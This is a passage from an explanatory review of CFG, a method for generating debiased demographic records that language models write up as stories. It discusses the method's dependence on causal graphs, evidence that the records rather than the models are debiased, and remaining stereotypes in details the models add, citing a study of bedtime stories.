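The method also needs a credible causal graph. A language model can propose one, but a plausible graph can still give a variable a role that changes what the method removes, as GPT-6 Astra's treatment of message content in the moderation example shows. The removal experiments wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because the researchers used the same graph to remove the effects and to check that they were gone. The researchers leave the effect of uncertain graphs to future work.

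Finally, CFG treats the background variables as one block, so an analyst using the American Community Survey can't keep the age difference between working men and women while removing the regional difference.

### Whether the language model is less biased

CFG doesn't change the model's weights. A program draws all the values that the experiments measured, and the model then copies them into a story, so a template with blanks for age, education and salary would probably have done as well. The values read back from the stories matched the sampled ones 98.7% to 99.99% of the time. In the reverse tests, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4-31B had the same average errors to two decimal places on all eight measures, as they would if both copied the same records without a mistake.

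The results are therefore good evidence that the records are debiased and that language models can write them up accurately, but not that the models themselves have become less biased. When the prompt gave Llama 3-8B only the population percentages and let it choose the values, its error was 12.42 points. As with a debiasing prompt, the model's usual biases return when somebody uses it without CFG or when CFG's classifier fails to flag a request.

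Even with CFG, the model generates every detail that isn't in the record. One sample story describes Martha, a woman aged 60–74 with some college education, a part-time job and a salary below $25,000, all facts from the record. The model added that she gardens and works as a library assistant, and no one measured whether it would have given a man the same hobby and job.

Research on bedtime stories gives reason to expect differences in such details. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, analyzed 62,873 stories from 16 models, using prompts that differed in whether the story was for a son or a daughter. The stories for sons emphasized agency (acting independently and taking charge) more and communion (warmth and connection with others) less. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that removing the measured effects doesn't guarantee stories free of stereotypes.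 A paired test could measure any that remain by giving the model each record once for a woman and once for a man, then comparing the jobs, hobbies and personalities it adds.
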